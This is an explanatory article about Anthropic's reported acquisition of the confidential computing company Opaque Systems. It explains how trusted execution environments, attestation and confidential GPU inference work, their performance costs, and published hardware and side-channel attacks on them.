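# Anthropic's acquisition of the confidential computing company Opaque

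## The acquisition and the company Anthropic bought

Opaque Systems is a San Francisco company that sold software for running AI on data too sensitive to show to outsiders, including the people who operate the computers. It grew out of the RISELab, a computer systems laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley. In October 2026, it announced its sale to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models.

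Encryption protects files on a disk and messages in transit, but a program ordinarily has to decrypt data to work on it. Whoever controls the machine can then read the data in its memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by running the program in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of the processor that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine and its operator, and keeps their memory encrypted. Because a remote customer cannot inspect the processor, the hardware also produces an attestation, a statement that identifies the code running in the TEE and is signed with a key in the hardware. The customer's software checks the attestation before sending the data.

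An AI model's user and its developer both have information to protect on the machine that runs it. A hospital that wants Claude to summarize patient files has to send them to someone else's computer for inference (running a trained model to produce an answer), and it doesn't want anyone there to read them. The developer wants to protect the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, because anyone who copies them has the model. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, announced before the deal, lists the security of model weights as one of two main reasons to adopt confidential computing tools.

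AI agents make the hospital's problem larger. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools such as databases or other programs. A single request can therefore pull in records that nobody typed into a prompt and move them through several systems with different owners.

### The announcement and the terms

Raluca Ada Popa, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-founder of Opaque, announced the sale on social media, and Opaque published its own notice, both by October 13, 2026. *Achiziție strategică cu rădăcini în România* (Dima, 2026), published late that evening in Bucharest (early afternoon in California), quoted from both by way of another Romanian news site, so the announcements may be a little older. The article's opening line credits Anthropic with the announcement, but the article later credits Popa, and it quotes only Popa and Opaque.

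Popa wrote that Anthropic was acquiring the company she had founded with students and a colleague at Berkeley. The passages Dima took from Opaque's notice are mostly about the company's past. According to these passages, the founders had built a company out of university research, helped to establish "confidential AI" (Opaque's name for AI that runs under confidential computing) as a field, and turned verifiable AI from an idea into working technology. Tătaru (2026), in *Un startup co-fondat de românca Raluca Ada Popa și de Ion Stoica*, drew on the same notice to describe how Opaque began by keeping data private and then moved on to systems that let an organization check for itself how its AI systems and agents behave.

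The most specific account of Anthropic's aims is *IA et informatique confidentielle* (2026), published on October 14 by the French trade outlet LeMagIT. According to the article, Anthropic intends to use confidential computing to make AI agents' workflows more secure. LeMagIT also suggested that homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without ever decrypting them, might follow. The suggestion has some basis, because Opaque had bought technology of this kind earlier in the year.

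Journalists described the stage of the deal differently. Tătaru wrote on October 14 of an agreement under which Anthropic buys Opaque, as did Georgescu (2026) a day later in *Startup co-fondat de românii Raluca Ada Popa și Ion Stoica, vândut colosului*. The headline of Dima's article uses the future tense. *Romanian co-founded tech company Opaque acquired by Anthropic* (2026), a press summary from October 14, reports that Opaque had announced a purchase already made. By October 19, Kovacs (2026) had written in the trade publication SecurityWeek, in *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems*, that Anthropic "has acquired" the company. Signing a contract and completing a purchase are separate events, sometimes weeks apart, and news writers use "acquires" for either. The two companies clearly had an agreement by October 13, but the wording of these reports makes it less clear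 whether they had completed the purchase by October 19.

LeMagIT reported that Anthropic was absorbing both Opaque's technologies and its teams. In *Anthropic、機密AI企業Opaque Systemsの技術・人材を獲得*, published on a Japanese security news site on October 22, 三村 (2026) also described an acquisition of technology and talent, but added that Opaque itself was moving toward closing down as Anthropic took in its team, which earlier coverage had not mentioned.

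The word "acquisition" covers more than one kind of transaction. A buyer can purchase a company's shares, taking on all its contracts and debts, and may close the product later. Or the buyer can purchase selected assets, such as code and patents, and hire the staff, leaving the old company to settle its obligations and dissolve. Opaque winding itself up would fit an asset purchase slightly better, but from outside a share purchase followed by a shutdown would look much the same. The difference matters to Opaque's customers because after a share purchase Anthropic would own the company that owes them a service, whereas an asset purchase may leave their contracts with a company that is going out of business.

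The purchase price is not public, as Tătaru reported. There also appears to be no public count or list of the employees moving to Anthropic. Anthropic has since filed a Form S-1, the registration statement that a company submits to the US securities regulator before it first sells shares to the public. The filing is unlikely to give the terms of the purchase, because US rules require separate accounts for an acquired business only when it is large relative to the buyer, with the lowest threshold at 20 percent on any of several tests. Investors valued Opaque at about $300 million in February 2026, far too little to reach that threshold for Anthropic.

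Popa, the founder who broke the news of the sale, does not seem to be part of the team joining Anthropic. According to Dima, she has worked at Google DeepMind since November 2024 as a principal research scientist, coordinating security and privacy research for Gemini, Google's competitor to Claude. Tătaru gives her current title as Head of Gemini Security. Both journalists described her Google job as current in the week of the deal, and neither reported a move. She remained Opaque's president until December 2024, almost two years before the sale, and has taught at Berkeley since 2015.

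### From a Berkeley project to a $300 million company

Popa, Ion Stoica, Rishabh Poddar, Chester Leung and Wenting Zheng founded Opaque. Stoica is presumably the "colleague" mentioned in Popa's post, and the other three the students. He is a Berkeley professor and, Tătaru reports, still teaches there. He has also started several companies, the largest of which is the data analytics firm Databricks. At least two of the five founders therefore had other main jobs when Anthropic bought Opaque.

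Sources disagree on when Opaque was founded, but 2021 has better support than 2019. Tătaru dates the founding to January 2021, relying on Popa's LinkedIn profile, so the date includes a month and comes from a founder's own account of her career. Channel Post MEA's *OPAQUE Acquires Cryptographic AI Technology from TII* gives 2019, which may mark some step between the laboratory and the business. The notice of October 2026 dates the start of the research to ten years earlier, which roughly matches the 2017 publication of a research system also called Opaque. Dima's article treats the research project and the company as one, saying that Opaque was founded ten years ago and then that Popa co-founded it in 2021.

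The founders first set out to sell a way for organizations to analyze data together. When Opaque Systems announced its Series A (the first large round of venture funding), it described its business as commercializing MC2, an open-source project the founders created at Berkeley that runs analytics inside TEEs. *Developing AI for Confidential Computing*, by the Opaque investor Walden Catalyst, explains the commercial opening: the hardware for confidential computing existed, but sharing data between parties and running analytics on it remained a major challenge. For example, two banks looking for the same fraudsters could each submit encrypted customer records to a joint analysis without either bank seeing the other's records.

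Opaque then changed its product in response to large language models. BigDATAwire (2025) describes Opaque's first commercial product as a gateway between a company's own AI application and an outside language model, which kept sensitive details in prompts from reaching that model. The Series A announcement had already advertised an analytics platform, though that may not yet have been a finished product. By January 2025, Opaque also had an offering for AI agents that work across several systems.

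Opaque raised $55.5 million in total, including $22 million in its Series A. On February 12, 2026, Opaque (2026) announced a $24 million Series B at a post-money valuation of approximately $300 million, which includes the new investment. This implies that the Series B investors received about 8 percent of the company. The remaining $9.5 million presumably came from earlier seed funding. Walden Catalyst led the Series B. Existing investors Intel Capital, Race Capital, Storm Ventures and Thomvest also took part, as did a new investor, the Advanced Technology Research Council, a government body in Abu Dhabi.

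Opaque's $300 million valuation is the best available guide to the size of the deal, but it is a rough one. Investors set it when they bought a small stake in a company they expected to grow. A buyer that wants the engineers and the code, and is content to see the business close, would value the company differently and could have paid well above or well below that figure.

In the year before the sale, Opaque, led by chief executive Aaron Fulkerson, bought cryptographic technology from the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), the Abu Dhabi council's applied research arm. According to Channel Post MEA, the purchase included methods for training models on confidential data, among them homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation, in which several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs. This technology is the basis for LeMagIT's remark about homomorphic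 encryption. On August 25, seven weeks before the sale, Opaque (2026) announced TRACE, an open format for signed records of what an AI agent did, with partners including TII and the chipmakers AMD and Intel.

In May SiliconANGLE (2026) named four Opaque customers: the business software company ServiceNow, the consultancy Accenture, the consumer debt buyer and collector Encore Capital Group, and Anthropic. Encore is perhaps the clearest example of the market, since a debt collector's files are largely records of people's financial troubles. Stoica told SiliconANGLE that the typical customer holds data "too sensitive to use and too valuable to ignore." Fulkerson, who was selling rules enforced by hardware, went further, arguing that only such rules make it safe to use AI agents on regulated systems. The case for the product doesn't require so strong a claim. A bank can also reduce the danger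 by giving an agent access to fewer records, or by running a model on its own machines.

Anthropic's place on that list means it was buying one of its suppliers. Opaque's February announcement had been vaguer, naming Anthropic among companies that had "adopted and endorsed" confidential AI, which could equally mean the general technique or Opaque's software. SiliconANGLE's wording three months later is less ambiguous.

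### What happens to the service

For Opaque's other customers, the most important report is 三村's, that Opaque is winding down its business while its open-source work continues. Neither a closing date nor terms for customers who have to move appear to be public. Continued open-source work gives some help to organizations that have built on Opaque's published formats or code, but it does not replace a commercial service, because someone still has to run the software, patch it, and respond at any hour when an attestation fails.

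Some of these customers also lose an independent supplier. Opaque's gateway was designed to keep a company's secrets away from outside language models, and Anthropic makes such models. A buyer of the gateway could regard Opaque as a neutral party between itself and the model's developer. If Anthropic offers the same protections as part of Claude, the customer will rely on the developer for protection from that same developer. Attestation is supposed to make this tolerable, because the customer checks a signature from the hardware instead of taking the developer's word. But the customer, or someone the customer trusts, still has to know what the attested code does, and a separate supplier had been doing part of that work.

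### Anthropic's other purchases

Opaque was at least the fifth company whose business or staff Anthropic had taken over in fourteen months, and the earlier deals give some idea of what to expect.

In August 2025 Anthropic hired the three co-founders of Humanloop, a company that helped businesses manage and evaluate their AI applications, along with several of its engineers and researchers. Bowden (2025) reported in *Anthropic Welcomes Humanloop Leadership and Talent to Its Team* that Anthropic did not technically acquire Humanloop's assets or intellectual property. This made the deal purely an "acqui-hire", in which a company takes on another's staff. The Opaque deal apparently goes further, since both LeMagIT and 三村 say that Anthropic is also getting the technology.

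As with Opaque, Anthropic already depended on the products of two of the other companies it bought, Bun and Stainless. It bought Bun in December 2025 (Çıtak, 2026). Bun makes software that runs JavaScript programs, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs on it. On May 18, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it was acquiring Stainless, which generates software development kits, the libraries programmers use to connect their code to an online service. Stainless had produced every official Anthropic kit since the early days of Anthropic's programming interface, and hundreds of other companies also relied on it. It also made tools for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the open protocol AI agents use to call tools and access data sources. Opaque had been working on security for the same protocol in a project called Confidential MCP.

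The Vercept acquisition is the closest match for what happened to Opaque's product. Anthropic (2026) announced it on February 25, 2026, saying it would advance Claude's ability to operate a computer as a person does. Vercept's product, Vy, was an agent that could control a remote MacBook. The American Bazaar reported that Anthropic would shut Vy down on March 25, giving users four weeks. The finances also look similar. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic acquires AI startup Vercept to enhance Claude’s computer use features* (2026), Anthropic disclosed no terms, and Vercept had raised more than $50 million, close to Opaque's total.

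So it is not unusual for Anthropic to leave a price undisclosed or to close a product whose makers it wants for work on Claude. Vercept's four-week shutdown schedule is a poorer guide to Opaque. A person who loses Vy can go back to using the mouse, but a company that has routed regulated data through Opaque has to find a replacement, have its security staff examine it, and perhaps explain the change to a regulator. Such customers usually have contracts with notice periods, and a shutdown on Vercept's schedule, in mid-November, would have been very hard on them.

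## How hardware protects data while it is being processed

Any replacement that Opaque's former customers choose will probably use the same processor features Opaque did. AMD, Intel and Nvidia build these features, and the large cloud companies rent out machines that have them.

A hospital might want to summarize its patient records with a language model that runs in another company's cloud. Without a trusted execution environment (TEE), the records are readable in the rented machine's memory, however well the hospital encrypts them in transit.

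Cloud companies run their customers' software in virtual machines, which behave like separate computers although many of them share one physical machine. A program called the hypervisor creates the virtual machines and divides the processor and memory among them. On an ordinary server, the hypervisor can read everything inside the virtual machines, and so can the company's administrators or an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, an article in *Communications of the ACM* about AMD's technology, notes that data can also be exposed through a crash dump, the copy of memory that software saves when something fails. The customer might never find out about any of these exposures.

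Homomorphic encryption would process the records without decrypting them, but it is far too slow for language models. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports that its computational overhead can reach 10,000 times that of ordinary computation, and that even simple image-recognition networks take minutes. A TEE leaves the computation unchanged and restricts who can see the memory.

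### Shielding the memory

A cloud machine that has an AMD processor with SEV-SNP can run a virtual machine as a TEE. When the virtual machine starts, the hardware gives it its own random encryption key. An encryption engine on the chip then encrypts whatever the virtual machine writes to its private memory and decrypts it when the virtual machine reads it back. The hypervisor still controls when the virtual machine runs and how much memory it gets, but can no longer see what the private memory contains.

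Even when memory is encrypted, an operator who can't read a page can still overwrite it, for example with an older encrypted copy of it, so that the program runs on stale data. SEV-SNP therefore keeps a table with a 16-byte entry for every 4-kilobyte page, which takes up about 0.4 percent of memory. Each entry records which virtual machine owns the page and the page's address within that machine. The processor checks the table when software or a device tries to use the page, and it blocks the hypervisor from writing to pages that belong to a virtual machine.

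If the hospital sent its records at this point, the hypervisor could not read them in memory, but the program inside the virtual machine could. The cloud company loaded that program, and a dishonest operator could start a fully shielded virtual machine whose software copies every record to an outside server. So the virtual machine starts with no secrets in it, and the hospital sends the records only once it knows what software is running.

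### Measuring the program

To find out, the hospital needs a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash of the loaded code and settings. A hash function turns an input of any length into a short fingerprint. For the functions used here, nobody knows a practical way to construct a second input with the same fingerprint.

Intel describes the measurement in its September 2025 specification for TDX, the counterpart to SEV-SNP. The hypervisor adds memory pages to the new virtual machine one at a time. The TDX module, Intel-signed software that runs in a protected mode of the processor, adds each page's address to a running SHA-384 hash, followed by the page's contents in 256-byte chunks. The hypervisor can leave a page's contents out of the hash, but if the approved build included them, the hashes won't match. Once the hypervisor finishes the build, the module fixes the hash and accepts no more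 pages.

Suppose the approved program deletes each patient's record after summarizing it, and someone at the cloud company changes one byte so that the program keeps a copy. (One byte is enough to reverse an "if" in machine code.) About half of the hash's 384 bits will change. The processor still runs the altered program, because nothing in the hardware specifies which program the hospital wanted. But a check on the hospital's side then finds that the measurement doesn't match the approved one, and the hospital withholds the key to the records. Correcting a spelling mistake in an error message would have the same result, so someone has to approve a new measurement for every software update.

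The start-up measurement covers only what the hypervisor loads at the beginning, which is often just the firmware that starts the operating system. The operating system itself and the program that runs the model come later, from disk. TDX has four further registers for recording them. Each register starts at zero, and software in the virtual machine can change it in only one way, by adding an item *x*:

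new value = SHA-384(old value followed by *x*)

Because each value depends on all the earlier ones, a program can add to the record but can't remove its own entry. Each stage of the start-up has to measure the next before running it. If the altered byte is in the program that runs the model, it will change the value in one of these registers, provided the earlier stages measured correctly.

### From signed report to decryption key

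The measurement is in the cloud, and the hospital needs a trustworthy copy of it. The usual names for the parties to this exchange come from *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published as an informational document rather than a formal standard. The attester is the machine that has to prove what it is running, here the virtual machine in the cloud. A verifier examines the proof, and a relying party, here the hospital, acts on the verifier's conclusion. One of the document's opening examples is a nearly identical case, in which a healthcare system refuses to send electronic records to a machine not known to be in a good state.

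The virtual machine generates a new public and private key, then requests an attestation report from the hardware. On an AMD chip, a small security processor separate from the main one produces the report. It contains the measurement, the firmware version numbers, and a 64-byte field that the virtual machine can fill with any data, typically a hash of its new public key. The security processor signs the report with a key that is unique to the chip and depends on the firmware version, so a chip running old firmware with a known flaw can't sign a report as if its firmware were up to date.

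Intel's usual procedure has an extra step. The processor first protects the report with a secret that only it can use, so only the same machine can check it. A signing program running in a TEE on that machine then checks the report and signs a version that outsiders can verify.

The report includes a public key so that the hospital can encrypt its messages in a way that only the virtual machine described in the report can decrypt. Without the key, the cloud operator could show the hospital a genuine report from a trustworthy virtual machine and then connect the hospital to a different machine.

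To establish that the report is genuine, the verifier follows its signature back to a certificate from the chip maker. AMD, for example, issues these certificates only for its own chips. To establish that the program is one the hospital accepts, the verifier compares the measurement with a list of approved ones, which Birkholz and colleagues call reference values. The list could come from the company that wrote the software. A more cautious hospital could have an expert inspect the source code, build the program and work out the expected measurement independently.

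The report can reach the verifier by two routes. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the background-check model, the hospital receives the report and forwards it to the verifier, much as an employer would check a reference. In the passport model, the virtual machine sends the report to the verifier itself and then presents the result to any customer who asks, which is convenient for a service with thousands of customers. In both models, a hospital that relies on a verifier run by the cloud company must again trust that company.

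If the checks succeed, a keyserver releases the key that decrypts the records. The keyserver, which the hospital can run itself, gives decryption keys only to software whose attestation it accepts. It encrypts the records' key with the virtual machine's public key before sending it. Until then, the cloud company has held only encrypted records, which it could not have read on any hardware. Only the software inside the TEE can use the key, whereas in an ordinary virtual machine the hypervisor could read the key from memory and the operator could use it to decrypt every record. If even one byte of the approved program had been changed, the verifier would have rejected the measurement and the keyserver would not have released the key.

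The model's developer can protect the weights in the same way. It acts as a second relying party, checking the same virtual machine before releasing its own key. The RFC lists this use too. Anthropic's design for Claude also relies on a keyserver.

### Running the model and returning the answer

The program decrypts the records, the model writes a summary, and the program encrypts the summary for the hospital before sending it. In an ordinary virtual machine, the operator could read the records, the summary and all the intermediate results. With the TEE, the operator sees encrypted messages going in and out, including their size and timing. The operator can still turn the machine off, since confidential computing does not guarantee that a service will stay available.

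The approved program can still leak the records. If it writes summaries to an unencrypted log, or sends a patient's details to an outside search tool, the operator of the log or tool can read them, and the attestation remains valid. *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) makes the same point about rules for AI agents: an attestation can prove which policy the TEE loaded, but not that the policy is the right one. The paper also leaves side channels and physical attacks on the machine as separate problems. The hospital has to trust fewer parties than before, but it still has to trust the chip maker and whoever examined the program.

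### Part of a program or a whole virtual machine

Intel's older technology, SGX, dates from 2015 and protects part of a single program. The hospital could put just the code that handles patient records inside the TEE and keep the operating system and the rest of the application outside, so there would be relatively little code to inspect. Programmers used to have to split their software by hand to do this. Newer tools such as Gramine avoid the split by putting a whole application inside the TEE with a small substitute for the operating system, but Chrapek and colleagues still found SGX considerably harder to use than TDX for complex software.

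SEV-SNP and TDX protect a whole virtual machine. AMD has shipped processors with SEV-SNP since early 2021, and an application that already runs in a cloud virtual machine can move into a protected one without changes. But the operating system and all its services are then inside the TEE, and a flaw in any of them might expose the records. According to an Intel white paper, users of a TDX virtual machine must also trust the processor, the TDX module, some other Intel-signed code, and the program that signs attestations. They do not have to trust the hypervisor, the BIOS, attached devices, or the machine's administrator.

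AMD uses its ownership table and security processor for the work that Intel does with its TDX module. The difference matters little to the hospital, except that it would need a verifier that can read the right kind of report, and a measurement made on one system wouldn't match one made on the other.

### Getting the records to the GPU

Large language models usually run on GPUs, which are separate devices that can't read the virtual machine's private memory. Nvidia's confidential mode, introduced with the H100 generation, extends the protection to the GPU. The mode works only with a processor TEE such as SEV-SNP or TDX. Nvidia has published little about how the mode works, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) pieces this together from patents, the open parts of the driver, and experiments on an H100 in an AMD server.

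When the GPU starts in confidential mode, a firewall blocks the host machine from accessing the protected part of the GPU's memory and nearly all of its control registers. Gu and colleagues tried to read all roughly four million register positions from the host and got back a zero in 99.78 percent of cases. Another 1,042 positions still returned values, and an outsider can't tell whether they matter because Nvidia does not document them all.

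The driver in the virtual machine and a controller on the GPU then agree on a shared secret, from which they derive 44 separate keys for different kinds of traffic. The GPU also produces its own attestation, signed with a key that traces back to a secret built into the chip. Software in the virtual machine compares the GPU's measurements with a list of good values from Nvidia before the hospital's data reaches the GPU.

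The driver sends a patient's record to the GPU by encrypting it inside the virtual machine and copying the result to a staging buffer, which is ordinary memory that the virtual machine, the GPU and the hypervisor can all reach. The hypervisor can read only encrypted data there. The GPU fetches the data, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into its protected memory. It then encrypts the model's answer and returns it by the same route. Each transfer uses a new counter value, so the GPU rejects an old message if someone resends it. Without confidential mode, the record would cross the connection unencrypted, and the host could also read it from the GPU's memory.

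Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU but leaves most of their metadata unencrypted, so a hostile host could follow the sequence of commands and perhaps disrupt it. The H100 also doesn't encrypt its own memory, relying instead on the firewall and on the difficulty of tapping memory chips sealed in the same package as the processor. It doesn't encrypt NVLink, the fast direct connection between GPUs, either, which is a serious limitation for models too large for a single GPU. According to Chrapek and colleagues, Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both the memory and NVLink.

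### What the protection costs

Recent measurements of the slowdown range from almost nothing to more than a third. Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested an H100 in Microsoft's cloud. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports tests on an H100 in Google's cloud. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, June 2026) reports tests on a server with eight B200s. Throughput here means the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the system produces per second.

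| Study | Hardware | Model | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100, AMD processor | Llama2 7B | 4.4–7.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Intel TDX | Mistral-7B | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Intel TDX | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, Intel TDX, standard software | Qwen3-8B | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s, Intel TDX, tuned software | MiniMax-M2.7 (229B) | 1.5% |
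| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, Intel TDX, tuned software | MiniMax-M2.7 (229B) | About 3% |

Wang and colleagues report throughput gaps of 17.7 and 21.1 percent because they divide by the slower, protected speed, whereas the table measures all losses relative to the unprotected speed. They also found that users waited 21.8 percent longer for the first token of an answer from Mistral-7B and 27.8 percent longer from Qwen3-30B-A3B. The protected Qwen system reached its limit at about 32 simultaneous requests, and the unprotected one at about 40.

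Asad and Grunseid best explain why the results vary so much. GPU calculations run at nearly full speed in confidential mode, but sending the GPU a piece of work takes about 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.5. The delay adds up because a model produces its answer one token at a time, and each token can take many submissions. When they ran Qwen3.5-9B with vLLM, a popular program for serving models, each step needed about 185 submissions, which added 2.3 milliseconds to the 4.5 it otherwise took.

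Software can avoid much of this slowdown by recording a sequence of operations and submitting it all at once. In a synthetic test that imitated a language model, this reduced the time per step from 2.41 times to 1.04 times what it was without protection.

The losses of 34 to 39 percent had a related cause. SGLang, another serving program, normally copies each new token back from the GPU while the GPU is already working on the next. In confidential mode, the standard version had to wait for each copy to finish, which left the GPU idle. A patch moved the copying to a separate worker. With the patch and a different model, Qwen2.5-72B, the median loss across ten combinations of input and output length was 1.2 percent, and the worst was 6.5 percent.

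Both authors work at Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits if people believe the slowdown is small. But they published their bad results along with the good ones, and they ran each comparison on the same machine, changing only whether the protection was on. Wang and colleagues did not investigate what caused the slowdown they measured, so it's unclear how much tuning would reduce it. For a hospital renting a standard setup, their advice to reserve 15 to 25 percent more capacity seems a safer starting point than the 1.5 percent figure.

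The hospital's work may also be a difficult case, because summarizing a patient's history means reading a long input and writing a short output, and reading the input can generate a lot of encrypted traffic between GPUs. With inputs of 32,000 tokens and outputs of 256, Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 14.5 percent for MiniMax-M2.7 on four GPUs, even with the patches, but only 1.9 percent for Qwen3.5-397B on eight. The models differ, but the main reason for the gap appears to be how the software divided the work. The MiniMax setup split a part of the model called attention between GPUs, which then had to exchange results at every layer, while the Qwen setup did not split it.

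Loading a model also takes much longer. Asad and Grunseid measured transfers to the GPU at 3.5 gigabytes per second in one test, compared with 51.6 without protection. At those speeds, loading 100 gigabytes of weights would take about half a minute instead of two seconds. The delay would matter mainly for a service that keeps switching models.

A hospital with a small model and few requests could do without the GPU. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama2 on Intel server processors alone and lost 4.8 to 6.2 percent of throughput with SGX and 5.5 to 10.7 percent with TDX, compared with the same machine without a virtual machine. The losses grew when they spread a model over two processors, reaching 12 to 24 percent with TDX. At cloud prices, generating text on a protected H100 GPU cost up to twice as much as on a protected processor when few requests were handled together, but the costs were similar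 at about 128 requests.

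## Attacks on the hardware and what they leave standing

A TEE protects a hospital against some attackers and not others. A product's threat model lists the attackers it should withstand and what each can do. For a TEE in the cloud, the list includes people who control the hypervisor and usually those who control the BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine. The hospital still has to assume that the chip maker is honest, that the chip and its firmware work correctly, that the code inside the TEE doesn't give the data away and, for most products, that the attacker can't touch the machine. Researchers have found failures of every assumption except the chip maker's honesty, which outsiders have few ways to test.

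### The chip maker and its firmware

Every check in an attestation depends on a root of trust, a component that is assumed to be trustworthy. Here the root of trust is a key that the chip maker builds into the chip or certifies. A dishonest maker could certify a key that isn't in any chip and use it to sign attestations for a TEE that doesn't exist. There is no public evidence that Intel, AMD or Nvidia has done this, but outsiders can inspect only part of what these companies build. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), in *FABRICKED*, studied how AMD's chips protect their internal memory routing but gave up on studying Intel's because Intel's checks are proprietary and undocumented. Gu and colleagues had similar trouble with the closed parts of Nvidia's system.

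There is much more evidence about honest mistakes. In 2018, *Foreshadow* exploited a flaw in the way Intel processors run instructions ahead of time. It used software alone to read memory that SGX was supposed to protect and to extract the keys that sign attestations. Intel released new processor firmware and renewed the keys, so that a verifier could tell a repaired machine from an unrepaired one. *SGX.fail*, a later survey, lists hardware attacks on nearly every TEE then in use.

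Intel's newer TDX has also had flaws. Google engineers spent five months of 2025 reviewing two advanced features of the TDX module with Intel and found five vulnerabilities and 35 lesser weaknesses, according to Neowin's *On Windows Patch day, Google helped Intel improve a major security feature* (2026). Intel patched all five vulnerabilities. In August 2026, Intel (2026) announced further high-severity flaws in the module, along with firmware updates to fix them.

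AMD fared worse over the year. When a server starts, its security processor fills in SEV-SNP's page-ownership table. In the Fabricked attack, which requires no physical access to the server, a malicious BIOS misroutes some of those writes inside the chip, so the table doesn't protect the memory it should. The hypervisor can then read and change the virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation reports.

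SEV-SNP's threat model includes an attacker who controls the hypervisor and BIOS, and AMD accepted Fabricked as a vulnerability. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) rates the vulnerability's severity at 5.9 out of 10 and lists fixes for four families of server processors. AMD released the fixes in November and December 2025, about four months before the bulletin.

Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (*BREAKFAST*, 2026) got a similar result using only the hypervisor. The security processor can write to places the hypervisor can't, and they tricked it into switching off the protection that keeps attached devices out of a TEE's memory. The attack worked every time on AMD's Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors and took between 1 and 25 milliseconds.

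Mior, another attack from ETH Zurich, became public in November 2026. The researchers redirected the security processor's writes to a graphics card they controlled, which again left part of the ownership table unset. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the researchers could then read and write a protected virtual machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. They also copied a harmless virtual machine's measurement into a malicious one, which then attested as harmless. *Mior* (2026), the team's own page, calls the attack software-only, although it requires a device such as a graphics card, and an AI server normally has several. The team tested one Zen 5 processor and considers Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected.

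Skyfall, which researchers from ETH Zurich and Google disclosed in the same week, leaks data from AMD processors without forging anything. A hypervisor can make a virtual machine fail to start, which leaves some of the machine's saved state in the processor's cache, and then recover that state through a timing flaw. The researchers obtained a disk-encryption key this way, but only after altering the test machine to pause while the key could be recovered. They say a real attacker could instead advance the virtual machine step by step to the same point. *SKYFALL* also describes using the method to recover AMD's decrypted processor updates.

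AMD can fix flaws of this kind, and the hospital's keyserver can reject any machine whose attestation shows older firmware. But the fixes take time. AMD learned of Fabricked in August 2025 and released its first fix in late November. For Mior, AMD lists security-processor firmware dated August 12, 2026, but it planned to give server makers the platform update only in December, a month after the attack became public. Each server maker then has to issue its own BIOS update.

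### The code inside and the traffic outside

Even on a correct chip, the hospital's program can leak data through a side channel, which is something other than the data itself, such as timing or message size. A program in a TEE shares parts of the processor, including the cache, with the hypervisor. If the memory locations the program reads depend on a secret, a hostile host can watch the cache and infer something about the secret. Researchers from the University of California San Diego, the German institute CISPA and Google demonstrated this against TDX in 2026. Intel replied in *TDXRay* (2026) that programmers can prevent such leaks by following its guidance on side channels. This leaves the defense to whoever writes the hospital's software, and the Berkeley group behind Opaque worked on ways to prevent these leaks.

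Other leaks occur after the answer leaves the machine. Chat services usually stream an answer, sending each piece as the model produces it, so anyone watching the connection can see the sizes of the messages and the gaps between them. Earlier studies had extracted information from token lengths, token counts, or the time a model took. In November 2025, Microsoft researchers showed in *Whisper Leak* that the sequence of sizes and gaps can reveal a prompt's topic.

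The researchers trained classifiers to pick out questions about the legality of money laundering from a large set of unrelated questions, and tested them on 28 language models. For many of the models, the classifiers scored above 98 percent on a measure that reaches 100 when a classifier finds every target conversation and raises no false alarms. A real eavesdropper would face a harder task, because few people ask about any one topic, so the researchers also estimated the results with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every target. For many models, they estimated that a classifier could still catch 5 to 20 percent of the targets without a false alarm. That rate would be too low for monitoring a particular patient or doctor, but it might be enough for a government looking for anyone who asks about a forbidden subject.

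The researchers tried adding random padding, sending several tokens together, and inserting dummy messages. Each made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it. OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure cloud adopted padding by adding a field of random text of varying length to each streamed message, and Mistral made a similar change. A TEE doesn't prevent this leak, because the leak is in traffic that has to cross a public network. A hospital that can wait for its summaries could turn streaming off, which would hide the timing of the answer's pieces but not its total length.

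### Attacks on the memory modules

An interposer is a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. It can record or interfere with the traffic between processor and memory. The rules that restrain the hypervisor don't affect an interposer, because the processor enforces them before the data reaches the memory.

The traffic is encrypted, but the encryption used in server chips has two weaknesses. Writing the same value to the same address always produces the same encrypted result, so an observer can learn to recognize particular values. The processor also can't detect when the encrypted data it reads back is out of date. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the move from personal computers to servers. Intel's original SGX had stronger protection but could cover only 512 megabytes of memory, and Intel gave up some of that protection to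 cover a terabyte.

Engineers used to regard such attacks as expensive. Chuang and colleagues cite a figure of about $170,000 from a 2020 paper on attacking TEEs through the memory connection. One of that paper's five authors was Popa. Four more recent attacks cost far less:

| Attack | Processors and memory | What the researchers obtained | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX, DDR4 memory | SGX attestation key | Under $1,000 |
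| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, DDR4 | Read and write access to SGX memory; ability to corrupt or replay encrypted memory | About $50 |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from a program in an AMD TEE | Under $1,000 |
| DDRop (2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | On TDX, a victim's memory and a forged measurement | $159 in parts |

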